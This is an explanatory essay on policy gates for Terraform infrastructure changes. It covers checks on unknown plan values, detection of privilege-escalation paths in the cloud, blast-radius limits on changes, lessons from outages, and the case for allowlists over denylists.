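A rule can also examine the expression behind an unknown value. The JSON plan has a `configuration` part that reproduces what the engineer wrote. It gives a `constant_value` for a fixed value and a list of `references` for an expression that refers to other objects. In the tutorial, the server's entry has only `ami` and `instance_type`, so a rule can detect that nobody chose an address setting. If an engineer writes `subnet_id = aws_subnet.private.id`, the identifier is unknown, but a rule can still read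 the reference and check that `aws_subnet.private` is on a list of approved subnets.

This method can still catch all-powerful access policies. In Terraform's `aws_iam_policy_document` block, the engineer lists actions and buckets in separate fields. The finished policy is unknown, but the list of actions is still a constant, so a rule can find the `*`. If the engineer instead writes the whole policy as one expression, any reference in it removes the constant, because `constant_value` exists only for expressions without references. A user reported the same limit on Microsoft's Azure in the forum thread *Sentinel checks of mixed values (references and constants)*. The list of permitted subnets mixed fixed text with a reference. The configuration part showed only the reference, and the plan marked the whole list as unknown.

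HashiCorp also leaves out expressions in dynamic blocks, which generate repeated settings from a list. Inside a module, the reference may be only to `var.subnet`, so the rule has to trace the variable back to the file that called the module. Such rules are long and depend on how engineers write their files.

### Checks during the apply

Terraform can also check a value at the moment it becomes available. An engineer can attach a precondition or a postcondition to a resource, as in this example:

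```
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  instance_type = "t2.micro"
  ami           = "ami-09b4b74c"

  lifecycle {
    postcondition {
      condition     = self.associate_public_ip_address == false
      error_message = "The server has a public address."
    }
  }
}
```

HashiCorp's *Custom Conditions* explains that Terraform evaluates such conditions as early as it can. If the value is known, a failure stops the plan. If not, Terraform waits until the apply, and what a failure can stop then depends on the kind of check:

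| Check | When it runs if the value was unknown | What a failure stops |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Before Terraform creates the resource | The resource and anything that depends on it |
| Postcondition | Just after Terraform creates the resource | Only what depends on the resource |
| Check block | At the end of the apply | Nothing; Terraform prints a warning |
| Terraform policy | After the apply has finished | Nothing; HCP Terraform reports an error |

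Of these, only the precondition can still stop Terraform from creating the server. It cannot test the server's own address, but it can test what determines that address. For example, it could require that the chosen subnet not assign public addresses. Even if Terraform has to create that subnet first, it will evaluate the condition before creating the server.

A postcondition suits values that can't be known beforehand. HashiCorp gives the example of a server's main disk, whose identifier Amazon assigns only when the server starts. After creating the server, Terraform looks up the disk and checks that it is encrypted. If it isn't, Terraform stops before creating anything that depends on the server, but leaves the server and its disk in place.

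Both kinds of condition sit in the same files as the infrastructure, so an engineer who proposes a change can delete the condition in that change. The security team can compensate with a rule on the plan. The plan's JSON has a `checks` part that lists each resource with conditions and gives the status "unknown" to those that can't be checked until the change is applied. If the gate can't yet decide on a server, it could let the server through only if it appears in that list. HashiCorp still calls the format experimental. The list also shows only that a condition exists, so someone has to read the condition.

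### Terraform policy and its three stages

Terraform policy lets a central team write rules that can wait for a value. The address rule would look like this:

```
resource_policy "aws_instance" "no_public_address" {
  enforcement_level = "mandatory"

  enforce {
    condition     = attrs.associate_public_ip_address == false
    error_message = "Servers must not have public addresses."
  }
}
```

According to HashiCorp's *Policy Configuration Reference*, the engine evaluates a policy as soon as it has all the values the policy refers to, so the policy's author doesn't choose the stage. Policies on the source or version of a provider or module therefore run during setup. The address rule runs after the plan if the plan contains the address, and a violation stops the run before anything changes. If the address is unknown, the rule runs after the apply, and HashiCorp notes that after a violation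 somebody has to repair the infrastructure by hand and deploy it again.

The engine postpones the check instead of treating the unknown value as a pass, so the violation is no longer missed silently. But whether a mandatory policy can block the run now depends on how the engineer wrote the file. If the file contains `associate_public_ip_address = true`, the value is known and the policy stops the run, but if the engineer leaves the line out, as in the tutorial, the value is unknown and the policy can only report the server after it is running. An engineer could therefore avoid the block by deleting one line. A team that needs to block the run should still require a fixed value, for example with an OPA or Sentinel rule on the plan.

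If one policy block tests both the server's size and its address, the engine has to wait until it has both values, according to HashiCorp. A forbidden size would then be caught only after the apply, even though the size was known in the plan. It is safer to put each condition on a value known only after the apply in its own policy and its own file, since HashiCorp states that the engine evaluates the policies in one file as a unit.

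A central check could catch more if it ran during the apply, when Terraform asks the provider to plan each resource a second time, once everything the resource depends on is in place. By then the engineer's expressions all have values, and the only unknowns are values the provider or the cloud has yet to choose. A policy evaluated at that point could stop a server whose forbidden setting came from another new resource. HCP Terraform doesn't offer this. According to HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results*, the evaluation happens after the apply is complete. Teams that run Terraform themselves have even less enforcement. When the beta came out, InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* reported that the standalone command was mainly for validating and testing policies, with full enforcement only in HCP Terraform.

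### What a late check can still prevent

A check that runs after a change is applied is more useful if it catches the fault before harm begins. An unencrypted disk is harmless while it is empty. If a postcondition fails before Terraform creates the service that writes customer records to the disk, the records stay safe and the team loses only some time. A Terraform policy would report the same fault only after the whole apply, when the service might already be writing records to the disk.

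Checking after the change is riskier when a server has a public address. If the firewall lets traffic through and the server runs vulnerable software, an attacker can reach it as soon as it starts. A check ten minutes later limits the exposure to roughly ten minutes plus the repair time. That is far better than leaving the server open for months, but it can't recover data that someone has already copied.

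A late check can also protect later servers if the team corrects the setting that caused the fault. AWS Config, Amazon's service for checking live resources, has a rule, *subnet-auto-assign-public-ip-disabled*, that reports subnets that automatically assign public addresses. After the team corrects such a subnet, new servers that leave the public-address setting blank will start without a public address. The existing server still needs to be repaired separately, and may have to be replaced. A pipeline could destroy it automatically, but if the apply had just replaced an old server with this one, destroying it would take the service down.

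## Dangerous combinations of resources that each pass

A gate that checks resources one at a time can approve a dangerous setup, even when the plan contains every value. Some safety properties are non-compositional: they depend on how resources connect, so a group can be unsafe even if each resource in it is acceptable.

Suppose a company has a server on Amazon's cloud and keeps customer records in a storage bucket. The server uses a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The danger depends on two settings together:

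| | The role cannot read the records | The role can read the records |
|---|---|---|
| The server is private | Safe | Safe |
| The server faces the internet | Safe | An outsider who takes over the server can read the records |

The company needs internet-facing servers for its website, and its billing program needs a role that can read the records. A gate that checks servers and roles with separate rules must accept both, so it will also accept them together. Better rules won't help if each still examines only one resource, because the gate must either allow the dangerous combination or ban a resource that is harmless on its own.

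### A path from the internet to the data

The dangerous case might consist of three resources, each of which passes its own rule:

| Resource | Settings | Rule that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Server `web` | Accepts web traffic from any address; uses the role `reports` | The remote-login port is closed to the internet |
| Role `reports` | May read files in `records` | No role allows every action |
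| Bucket `records` | Encrypted; refuses anonymous requests | No bucket is public |

If a flaw in the website's software lets a visitor run commands on the server, the visitor can request temporary credentials for `reports`, as any program on `web` can, and use them to download the records. The bucket's encryption doesn't prevent this, because Amazon's storage service decrypts files for any reader with the right permissions.

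The problem is easier to state as a graph, in the mathematical sense of points joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that somebody who controls A may be able to use B. The records are exposed if a chain of arrows leads from the internet to the bucket, or in other words if the bucket is reachable from the internet. Rego has a built-in function for this:

```
arrows := {
  "internet": {"web"},
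  "web": {"reports"},
  "reports": {"records"},
  "records": set()
}

deny contains "the internet can reach records" if {
  "records" in graph.reachable(arrows, {"internet"})
}
```

Removing any one of the three arrows empties the `deny` set.

Someone entered the arrows above by hand, but a real gate has to derive them, which is harder than searching them. For the first arrow, it needs the server's address, the server's firewall groups and any load balancer that passes traffic to the server. The last arrow depends on Amazon's access rules, which *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) summarises. Amazon combines policies on the role, the bucket and the whole organisation, and an explicit denial in any of them overrides every permission.

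A path can also be intentional. If the bucket held product photographs for the website, the company would want this path. The gate can distinguish intentional paths from mistakes only if somebody has labelled the sensitive buckets and keeps the labels correct.

### Permissions that lead to more permissions

An attacker who is allowed to change permissions can add arrows to the graph. Privilege escalation means using existing permissions to gain others that nobody meant to grant.

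Xu, Guo and colleagues, in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, give an example with three roles. The first role can act as the second, the second can act as the third, and the third can attach new permissions to the first. Whoever holds the first role can therefore act as the second, then the third, and use the third to make the first an administrator. No role can edit itself directly, so a rule against self-editing would pass all three.

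The example in Shevrin and Margalit's paper is harder to spot because both policies look careful. One lets a department's administrator role manage any role whose name begins with `dept2/`, except itself. The other restricts a confidential bucket to roles whose names begin with `dept1/`. An attacker with the administrator's credentials can still create a new `dept2/` role, give it broad powers over storage, switch to it, delete the bucket's policy and read the files.

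Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, describe a detector that searches for such sequences on Amazon's cloud. The points in its graph are users, groups, roles and services, each with a set of permissions. The arrows are "permission flows", along which one point's permissions pass to another. A flow is on if a server already uses a role, and off if the server could use the role but doesn't yet. The detector works in two steps:

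1. Pass permissions along every flow that is on, until no point gains anything new. If P(x) is the set of permissions that x holds, each round replaces P(x) with P(x) ∪ P(y) for every y that has an active flow into x.
2. If the attacker's point now holds a permission that can switch on another flow, switch it on and go back to step 1.

In the paper's running example, modelled on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, the attacker controls a server whose role has permission to take on a second role, which can read a bucket. Step 1 gives the server permission to take on the second role, step 2 activates that flow, and the next round of step 1 gives the server access to the bucket. The detector then reports the whole path.

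To find out what can switch on a flow, the researchers manually reviewed more than 14,000 Amazon operations and condensed them into 219 templates. These include obvious operations, such as adding a user to a group, and less obvious ones. For example, somebody who can replace the code of a program that runs with a powerful role can use that role's permissions, and somebody who can create a login key for another user can use that user's permissions.

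The 2026 revision of the paper compares TAC with three earlier detectors. The table shows the share of escalations that each one missed:

| Test set | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic setups | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 small public examples | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 real company setups | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for fixed lists of known patterns, and PMapper follows only chains of logins between users and roles. Escalation in both real setups took five or more steps, which probably explains the last row, though two cases are very few. The zeros for TAC also deserve less weight, because a language model wrote the synthetic setups from published attack techniques, so they are unlikely to contain a kind of escalation that nobody has described.

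Every test setup contained an escalation, so the tests also don't measure how often TAC would stop a harmless change. Hu and Khurshid put its precision at 100% because it reports only complete paths, but the company may have intended some of those paths. The security team of a large financial institution tried Shevrin and Margalit's detector on about 100 accounts. Every path it reported was real, but Shevrin and Margalit estimate that only about half of the findings needed fixing. Sixty percent of the paths had a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access.

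### Relations that make a deployment fail

A combination of resources can also make a change fail with no attacker involved. Azure, for example, rejects a virtual machine whose network card is in a different region, even if both regions are valid. Cloud providers document such constraints poorly, so Qiu, Kon and colleagues built a tool called Zodiac to discover them, described in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (2024).

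Zodiac first looks for habits in other people's code. The researchers gathered about 6,000 public Terraform projects for Azure, turned them into plans and searched for patterns that fit 84 templates, such as "if A connects to B, a certain field has the same value in both". They scored each candidate, "if X then Y", with two numbers:

- confidence = P(Y given X)
- lift = P(Y given X) ÷ P(Y)

Low confidence means many projects break the pattern. A lift near 1 means Y is about as common without X, so the two may be unrelated. The search produced about 9,800 candidates, and these filters removed about 5,600. GPT-4 helped fill in figures that appeared too rarely in the data, such as how many network cards each size of machine can take.

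Zodiac then tests the surviving candidates on Azure. It deploys a small configuration that obeys the candidate rule and a nearly identical one that breaks it, and accepts the rule if the first succeeds and the second fails. The second configuration must not break any other rule, because then the failure could have a different cause. For example, to test whether a network can have two gateways, Zodiac also has to add a second subnet, because one subnet can't hold two gateways, and the new subnet's addresses must not overlap with the old one's. A constraint solver works out these additional changes.

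After three days of testing, Zodiac had accepted 539 checks. The researchers found 29 of them to be wrong, leaving 510. They give no total for checks on relations between resources, but these seem common. Of the 12 check formats they present as representative, 7 are labeled "inter-resource", and 2 more limit how many other resources can connect to one.

The checks found errors in 85 of the projects used for testing, about 2%, and in four examples in the official documentation of Terraform's Azure provider. One example placed a network card in the same subnet as an application gateway, which needs a subnet to itself. It also gave the gateway a "Basic" internet address where Azure requires a "Standard" one. Changing only that word would have caused another failure, because a Standard address can't use the "Dynamic" allocation that the example specified.

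A policy gate could run checks like these on a plan and save engineers many failed deployments. But the method can't discover security rules, because it depends on the cloud rejecting a bad configuration, and Amazon would create `web`, `reports` and `records` without an error.

### Evaluating a whole environment

Some dangerous paths run through both a program's code and its cloud settings. In *Cloud Property Graph*, Banse, Kunz and colleagues (2022) join source code, deployment files and the live settings of cloud resources in one graph. They tried it on a sample application with four small services and seven planted weaknesses. In the worst one, the login page wrote passwords to its log, the system copied all logs to online storage, and anyone on the internet could read that storage.

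The researchers say that a code scanner would find the password in the log and a monitoring tool would find the public storage, but only the combined graph connects them. They also say that two competent teams can produce such a fault when the developers assume the storage is private and the people who run the cloud account assume nobody will put anything sensitive in public storage.

The same graph can show whether data leaves a region, which a database's `location` field can't show. In the test, it showed data flowing between a service in the United States and others in Europe. The researchers planted the faults and wrote a query for each kind, so the test shows that the graph can represent these problems but is weak evidence that an analyst would find faults nobody had thought to query.

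Google tries to avoid that dependence on queries by simulating an attacker. Makhija and Lagerström (2023) argue in *Why (and how) Google Cloud is adding attack path simulation* that querying a graph requires large collections of queries and often doesn't show what to fix first. According to Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths*, the service builds a model of the customer's environment using only read access. A virtual attacker then starts from the internet and tries known methods of reaching up to 1,000 resources the customer has marked as valuable.

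A resource's score is roughly the share of simulated attacks that reach it, multiplied by 10, 5 or 1 depending on the resource's value. If 40% of the attacks reach a bucket of the highest value, the bucket scores about 4. Google Cloud's *Toxic combinations and chokepoints overview* uses "toxic combination" for a group of issues that together create a path to a valuable resource. A "chokepoint" is a place where several paths meet, so one repair may close them all.

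A score of zero doesn't mean that a resource is safe, because the simulation leaves out malicious employees, undiscovered flaws, and any finding that somebody has muted. A team might mute a warning about an open port because the port is harmless by itself, and the simulation would then ignore a step that an attacker could still use. Muting a warning is therefore riskier than it looks to an engineer who is judging that one resource.

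### Why the plan is a poor place to look

The three parts of a dangerous path are often added at different times. Suppose that in March the data team creates `records` and the role `reports` for an internal program. In May the web team gives the role to `web`, then a private server hosting a staff dashboard. In July the network team opens the server to web traffic from the internet so that staff can use the dashboard from home.

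The July change completes the path, but its plan may show only a new firewall rule for ordinary web traffic, which the gate has to allow for public websites. Companies usually divide their infrastructure among many Terraform configurations, and each plan covers only one. If all the resources were in one configuration, a policy rule could find the path, because `resource_changes` also lists unchanged resources. If the firewall change had come first, the web team's change in May would have completed the path and looked just as ordinary.

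Even if the gate finds the path, it blocks whoever submitted the last change. The network team's request is reasonable, and the best fix may be to remove the role from the server, which only the web team can do. Google Cloud's service has a similar problem after deployment, because it opens separate cases for the issues within a toxic combination, and different people may be working on them.

Two pipelines can also run at once. If one attaches the role while the other opens the firewall, both gates may check the environment before either change takes effect, and both will find no path. To avoid missing the path, the company would have to make the changes one at a time or check again afterwards.

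### Checking a plan against the live environment

A gate can read more than the plan. OPA accepts other data alongside it, and Terraform policy can look up related resources. A gate could start from a graph of the live environment, add and remove arrows according to the plan, and block the change if a new path to sensitive data appears. This would catch the July change without blocking other changes because of paths that already existed. Shevrin and Margalit's detector already allows something close to this, because it reads the setup from a file that an engineer can edit to test a change. Hu and Khurshid suggest running TAC each time an engineer commits a change to permissions.

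Whether such a check is fast enough depends mostly on how much of the environment it covers:

| Tool | What it analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Banse and colleagues | Code and cloud settings of four small services | 19 seconds |
| Hu and Khurshid | Permissions of 251 users, roles and other entities | Under 40 seconds |
| Shevrin and Margalit | Permissions in 80 accounts | About 6.5 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,400 to 646,631 resources of all kinds | 5 minutes to 12 hours |

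Engineers would probably wait a minute for a gate's result, but not twelve hours. A gate can save time by using a stored copy of the graph, but it may then miss recent changes. Google's simulation runs about every six hours, and changing a resource doesn't trigger a new run, so the simulation can't serve as a gate in its present form.

The gate also needs permission to read the settings of every team's resources, so an intruder who took it over would get a map of the company's weak points. If teams withhold access, the graph will lack some arrows and can give the same empty result as it would for a safe system. Microsoft's *Overview of attack paths* warns that its own tool may show no paths when it lacks data.

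A second version of TAC, meant for outside auditors with partial access, asks the owner one question at a time about who holds which permission. With a limit of 100 questions, it missed 27% of the escalations in the synthetic setups but found both real ones within 60 questions. That is impressive for an audit, but 60 questions is too many to ask an engineer before each change.

Estimates of false alarms vary widely. Xu and colleagues report that teams at Amazon dismissed 7% of the findings from their tool, which scans services before launch. Most of the dismissed findings were accurate, but another safeguard already dealt with the problem. The 7% figure covers more than 100 kinds of check, many of them on single resources, so the rate for combinations could be higher. Google's engineers expected their simulation to produce too many paths to be useful, so they limited it to the easiest paths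 to the most valuable resources.

An easier approach is to use a broader rule that also bans some harmless combinations. The company could allow only roles whose names begin with `records-` to read customer records, and forbid servers with public addresses from using those roles. A server's entry in the plan normally contains both its address setting and the name that links it to its role, so a simple rule can check them. Some legitimate designs would need an exception, and a load balancer could still expose a server without a public address. The rule also relies on names, as the confidential bucket's policy did, so it protects the records only while nobody can create a differently named role and rewrite the policies that keep that role out.

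## Limits on how much one change may alter or destroy

Every rule described so far depends on somebody knowing in advance which setting, value or path is dangerous. An impact limit restricts the size of a change instead. If a plan would alter or destroy more than a fixed amount, the gate stops it, even if nobody can say what is wrong with it. Teams can measure size in three ways:

- A count of changes includes every resource that the plan creates, updates or deletes. A sample rule in Spacelift's *Plan policy*, part of the documentation for a service that runs Terraform for teams, rejects proposals that affect more than 50 resources.
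- A count of deletions includes only what the change would destroy. Microsoft has such a limit in Entra Connect, which copies a company's user directory to the cloud. If a run would delete more than 500 objects, the program stops before deleting any.
- A weighted score, or blast-radius score, gives points to each operation and adds them up. Spacelift has a sample rule of this kind too, with a limit of 100.

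A limit can stop mistakes that nobody thought to forbid. In February 2026, Cloudflare released a cleanup task to remove internet address ranges that customers no longer wanted it to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task requested ranges marked `pending_delete` but left the value blank, so the server returned every customer's ranges. The task withdrew about 1,100 of them, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. Few people would think to write a rule about that blank value, but a limit of 50 withdrawals an hour would have contained the damage. Cloudflare now plans to automatically stop changes that happen "too fast or too broadly". It has to build this into the address system because the deletions came from a running task and never appeared in a plan.

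### A score with a limit of 30

The Terraform tutorial from Open Policy Agent contains a complete scoring policy with these weights:

| Resource type | Delete | Create | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws_autoscaling_group` | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| `aws_instance` | 10 | 1 | 1 |

An autoscaling group is a set of servers that Amazon can enlarge or shrink automatically. The policy multiplies each weight by the number of matching operations in the plan and adds the results. The plan fails if the total is 30 or more. The policy also has a condition on access permissions, which doesn't affect the examples here.

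The tutorial's small plan creates one server group, one server and one launch configuration. The group adds 10 to the score, the server adds 1 and the launch configuration adds nothing, so the plan scores 11 and passes. The large plan creates two more groups, scores 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 and fails. But an engineer can submit the server and two of the groups first, for a score of 21, and the third group afterwards, for a score of 10. Both plans pass, and together they create the same infrastructure as the large plan that failed.

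A large change can pass if it is split into plans that each score less than the limit of 30 points. Deleting a server scores 10 points, so one plan can delete two servers, and fifty such plans can delete a hundred. Deleting a server group scores 100 points and can't be split into smaller operations, so a weight at or above the limit bans the operation outright. An engineer can still set the group's minimum and desired sizes to 0, which shuts down all its servers but appears in the plan as one update and scores one point.

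Replacing a server counts as a deletion plus a creation, because the policy checks separately whether `actions` contains "delete" and whether it contains "create", so the score is 10 + 1 = 11. Changing the disk image of the tutorial's server after the first apply replaces the server, which scores as much as building everything in the small plan. A plan that replaces two servers passes with 22 points, but one that replaces three fails with 33.

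The most serious gap is that the table of weights covers only two resource types. The policy adds nothing for any other type, so a plan that deletes production databases scores 0 no matter how many it deletes. Spacelift's sample gives unlisted types a multiplier of 1, which makes each deleted database worth 10 points, but a plan could still delete ten of them without exceeding 100.

### When size is a poor guide to harm

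The next table applies three measures to changes that are much more or much less dangerous than they look. The scores use Spacelift's weights of 10 for a deletion, 5 for an update and 1 for a creation.

| Change | Resources affected | Deletions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a role to perform every action | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Change a team's name in the tags of 300 servers | 300 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Rename the block that declares 300 servers | 600 | 300 | 3,300 |
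| Delete a container that holds other teams' resources | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The first change could give an attacker control of the whole account, yet it passes all three sample limits. A rule that reads the role's permissions would stop it, but some harmful permission changes would pass even that rule. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes one that let database users see details of tables they could already use. A query elsewhere then began returning duplicate rows, which pushed a configuration file past the 200 entries that Cloudflare's traffic software could accept. The software crashed, and most of the company's core traffic failed for about three hours. Neither a size limit nor a permission rule would have blocked the change. According to Tuber and Trumic, Cloudflare's broader remedy is to release configuration changes gradually, so that early failures can halt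 the rest of the release.

The two renaming cases show the advantage of counting deletions. Changing a tag on 300 servers normally leaves them running, but a limit based on the number of changes or on a score would block it. Renaming a resource block is more dangerous because Terraform treats it as deleting one block and adding another. Unless the engineer adds a `moved` block to link the old name to the new one, this one-word edit will destroy all 300 servers and build 300 new ones. A deletion limit would block this edit but allow the tag change. Microsoft warns of a similar problem in Entra Connect, where renaming a unit of the company's own directory can cause mass deletions in the cloud copy.

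The last row of the table could be an Azure resource group. According to Microsoft, deleting one also deletes everything in it. If the same Terraform configuration manages the contents, the plan lists every deletion, but if other teams created them, the plan shows only the deletion of the group. Since version 3.0, the Azure provider has by default refused to delete a group that still contains resources. Azure Verified Modules' *TFNFR36*, a guideline for people who write Microsoft's standard modules, calls for switching this safeguard off in tests, where automatically added resources would otherwise make the cleanup fail. Anyone who copies those test settings into production loses the protection.

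The number of deletions can also look right when each one cascades to other resources. In April 2022 the software company Atlassian wanted to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites. Atlassian (2022) reports that one team gave another the identifiers of the sites instead of the apps, and that the deletion interface accepted both. The script had already run on 30 sites with the right identifiers. On the next run it deleted 883 entire sites, each holding several products, in 23 minutes. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get them back. A deletion limit would probably not have helped, because the engineers expected hundreds of deletions and would have raised the limit beforehand. A score that gave a site far more points than an app could have exposed the mistake, provided the check looked up what each identifier referred to.

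### Weights for value and reversibility

A more useful score would reflect what a deletion destroys and how easily the company can recover it. Terraform can rebuild a plain server from its configuration, but it cannot recreate the orders in a database. A team could tag resources that hold such data and give any deletion of a tagged resource at least 30 points. The rule would have to read the tag from `before`, since `after` is empty on a deletion. It would also have to check for changes to the tag, or an engineer could remove the tag in one low-scoring change and delete the database in the next.

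Some objects are important enough that changes to them don't need to be scored. octoDNS, an open-source tool that manages the records connecting internet names to addresses, requires an explicit override for any change to a domain's root NS record. That record lists the servers that answer for the domain, so an error in it can make the whole domain unreachable.

Companies can also make deletions easier to reverse. After its outage, Atlassian promised "soft deletes", which keep the data recoverable for a time. In November 2022 it described a planned control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, and the customer could ask for the site back during that time. A mistaken request would still cut off the customer's access at once, but the mistake would be much quicker to undo.

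### Budgets over time

A budget over time counts earlier changes as well as the current one. Suppose the tutorial's gate added up the scores of all plans for the same environment over 24 hours. The plan worth 21 would pass, but the plan worth 10 would then bring the total to 31 and fail. OPA can make this check if the pipeline records past scores and supplies them with the new plan.

The team has to decide whose changes count toward the same budget. If each engineer has a separate budget, two engineers can get around the limit by splitting a change between them. If the whole environment shares one budget, a large rollout can block someone else's small repair later that day. A separate budget for deletions would cause fewer such conflicts, because routine updates would not use it up.

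The period a limit covers also matters. Entra Connect normally runs every 30 minutes, so, as Microsoft notes, its limit applies to the deletions seen in that time. A faulty process that stayed just within the limit could delete 500 objects per run, or 24,000 a day. A per-run limit doesn't prevent slow damage like this, but it gives people more time to notice it.

Limits set as a percentage of existing resources have the same weakness. octoDNS stops a run that would delete more than 30% of a domain's records, or update more than 30%, but only if the domain has at least ten. Three successive runs could still reduce 1,000 records to 700, then 490, then 343.

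### Deletion protection

Terraform has a setting that protects a single resource, whatever the rest of the plan contains:

```
lifecycle {
  prevent_destroy = true
}
```

If a resource's block sets `prevent_destroy` to true, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the object, including a plan to replace it. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* recommends the setting for objects that are hard to recreate, such as databases, but advises using it sparingly because it makes some legitimate changes impossible. If an engineer deletes the whole block, the setting is deleted with it, and Terraform destroys the object.

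A rule in the gate avoids this problem, because the deletion still appears in the plan:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
  resource.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in resource.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%v is a protected database", [resource.address])
}
```

Protection set in the cloud platform also blocks deletions that bypass Terraform. Azure's `CanNotDelete` lock, for example, applies to all users and roles, and a lock on a resource group covers everything inside it, including resources added later. However, people with the right permissions can remove the lock, and if Terraform manages it, one plan can delete both the lock and the resource it protects. The gate should therefore treat deleting a lock as seriously as deleting the resource.

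### Human review above the limit

Many large changes are legitimate, and some are urgent, such as replacing 200 servers to close a security hole. A gate can send large changes to a person instead of rejecting them. Spacelift's sample policies reject a proposed change that is too large, but if somebody merges it anyway, the run waits for a person to confirm or discard it.

Some ways of approving a large deletion leave more protection in place than others. In Entra Connect, an administrator temporarily switches the limit off, which also lets through any unwanted deletion made while it is off. Microsoft advises organisations that often need large deletions to raise the limit instead. In a related Microsoft service that creates and removes user accounts in other applications, a job that triggers the limit goes into quarantine until an administrator allows or rejects the deletions.

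Reviewers also need to see what the change will destroy. Atlassian's script had passed peer review, but the reviewers checked which interface it called and how, not what the identifiers referred to. A list of the affected objects, with their types and owners, would give reviewers a better chance of spotting the sites among the apps than a message such as "score 8,830, limit 100".

### How organisations choose a limit

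No published study appears to report how often impact limits on Terraform plans stop a change, or how many of the stopped changes would have done harm. The sample limits of 30, 50 and 100 come with no justification, and Spacelift calls its own score "contrived". Microsoft tells organisations to adjust its figure of 500 to suit their size.

octoDNS provides a rare record of a limit changing. Its developers originally allowed four updates or deletions, then replaced that number with 30% of the records. In April 2024 they added separate limits for each domain, because some domains change often and others hardly at all.

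The closest measurements concern ordinary code changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) tested a statistical model at Meta that estimates, from past incidents, how likely a change is to cause a serious one. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports what would happen if the company held back the riskiest changes:

| Share of changes held back | Share of serious incidents caught |
|---|---|
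| 5% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 27.9% |
| 50% | 84.6% |

Holding back 5% of changes at random would catch about 5% of the incidents, so the model is much better than chance. But even when it holds back half of all changes, it misses about 15% of the incidents. A hand-written table of weights might do worse, since nobody has fitted it to past incidents.

Meta uses a risk score to decide which code changes can skip human review. The cutoff is a percentile that depends on the source of the change (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, compared with 20% for automated sources without an established record and 50% for those with a good one. An AI tool's set of instructions is eligible only after 60 days without causing an incident, and has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Every change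 that meets its cutoff must still pass other checks, including a review by a language model.

When Meta relaxed a limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the system's approval rate reached 60%. Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This is weak evidence that the looser limit is safe, because the system selects changes that are already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues also don't give separate incident rates for before and after Meta relaxed the limit.

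Amazon's Prime Video is considering a similar score as an alternative to deployment freezes, which block every change during important live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports a precision of 93% and a recall of 79% on changes from 2024, so the model missed about a fifth of the risky ones. The researchers had not yet tried the model during a live event.

A team without such a model can still use the percentile method by scoring its last few hundred plans and setting the limit so that, for example, one plan in twenty goes to a person for review. This keeps the number of reviews manageable, but it doesn't show whether the limit catches the right plans. To find out, the team has to record which reviewed plans were harmful and check the scores of plans that passed and later caused an outage.

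## Allowlists, denylists and changes nobody foresaw

A size limit catches some changes that no other rule describes. A team can also decide in advance what the gate should do with all such changes.

A denylist is a list of forbidden changes, and an allowlist is a list of approved ones. If a change is on neither list, a gate that uses a denylist passes it and a gate that uses an allowlist blocks it.

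The "Env" tag rule works as a denylist, because it blocks untagged servers and passes every other type of resource. This policy is an allowlist of types:

```
default allow := false

approved := {"aws_instance", "aws_s3_bucket", "aws_security_group"}

allow if {
  every resource in input.resource_changes {
    resource.type in approved
  }
}
```

The first line makes `allow` false unless the rule at the bottom succeeds, and `every` requires each entry in the plan to have an approved type. The pipeline applies the plan only if `allow` is true.

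### A service launched after the rules were written

Amazon's ordinary storage buckets are part of a service called S3. In December 2025 Amazon released S3 Vectors, which stores the lists of numbers that programs use to search text or images by similarity. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Vectors is now generally available with 40 times the scale* (2025), S3 Vectors encrypts all data with Amazon-managed keys unless the customer chooses its own key.

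Suppose a company requires all stored data to be encrypted with its own key, and its gate has a rule that checks this for `aws_s3_bucket`. AWS Fundamentals lists Terraform's name for the new kind of bucket as `aws_s3vectors_vector_bucket`, so the rule doesn't match. The denylist passes a vector bucket encrypted with Amazon's key until somebody notices the launch and writes another rule. The allowlist above blocks the bucket until somebody approves the type, and that person can add the key requirement at the same time.

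Wildcards can reverse these results. HashiCorp's *resource_policy* explains that a Terraform policy can apply to every resource type with a given prefix. The pattern `aws_s3_*` misses the vector bucket, but `aws_s3*` matches it. In a denylist, the broader pattern might catch the new service, whereas in an allowlist it would approve it without review.

A new service can also open another route to existing data. AWS introduced S3 Files in April 2026 (*Announcing Amazon S3 Files, making S3 buckets accessible as file systems*). It lets servers read existing buckets as if they were shared disks. Its permissions begin with `s3files`, so a policy that denies a list of `s3:` operations doesn't match a request to create an S3 Files access point. Other permission checks still apply, but nobody writing a policy before then could have considered this route.

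### Fail-safe defaults

The preference for allowlists is older than cloud computing. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" as a design principle: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

They argue that in a large system, people will not think carefully enough about some objects, so it is safer if those objects start without permission. They also argue that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse legitimate requests, and users soon complain. A faulty mechanism for excluding requests tends to allow ones it should block, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

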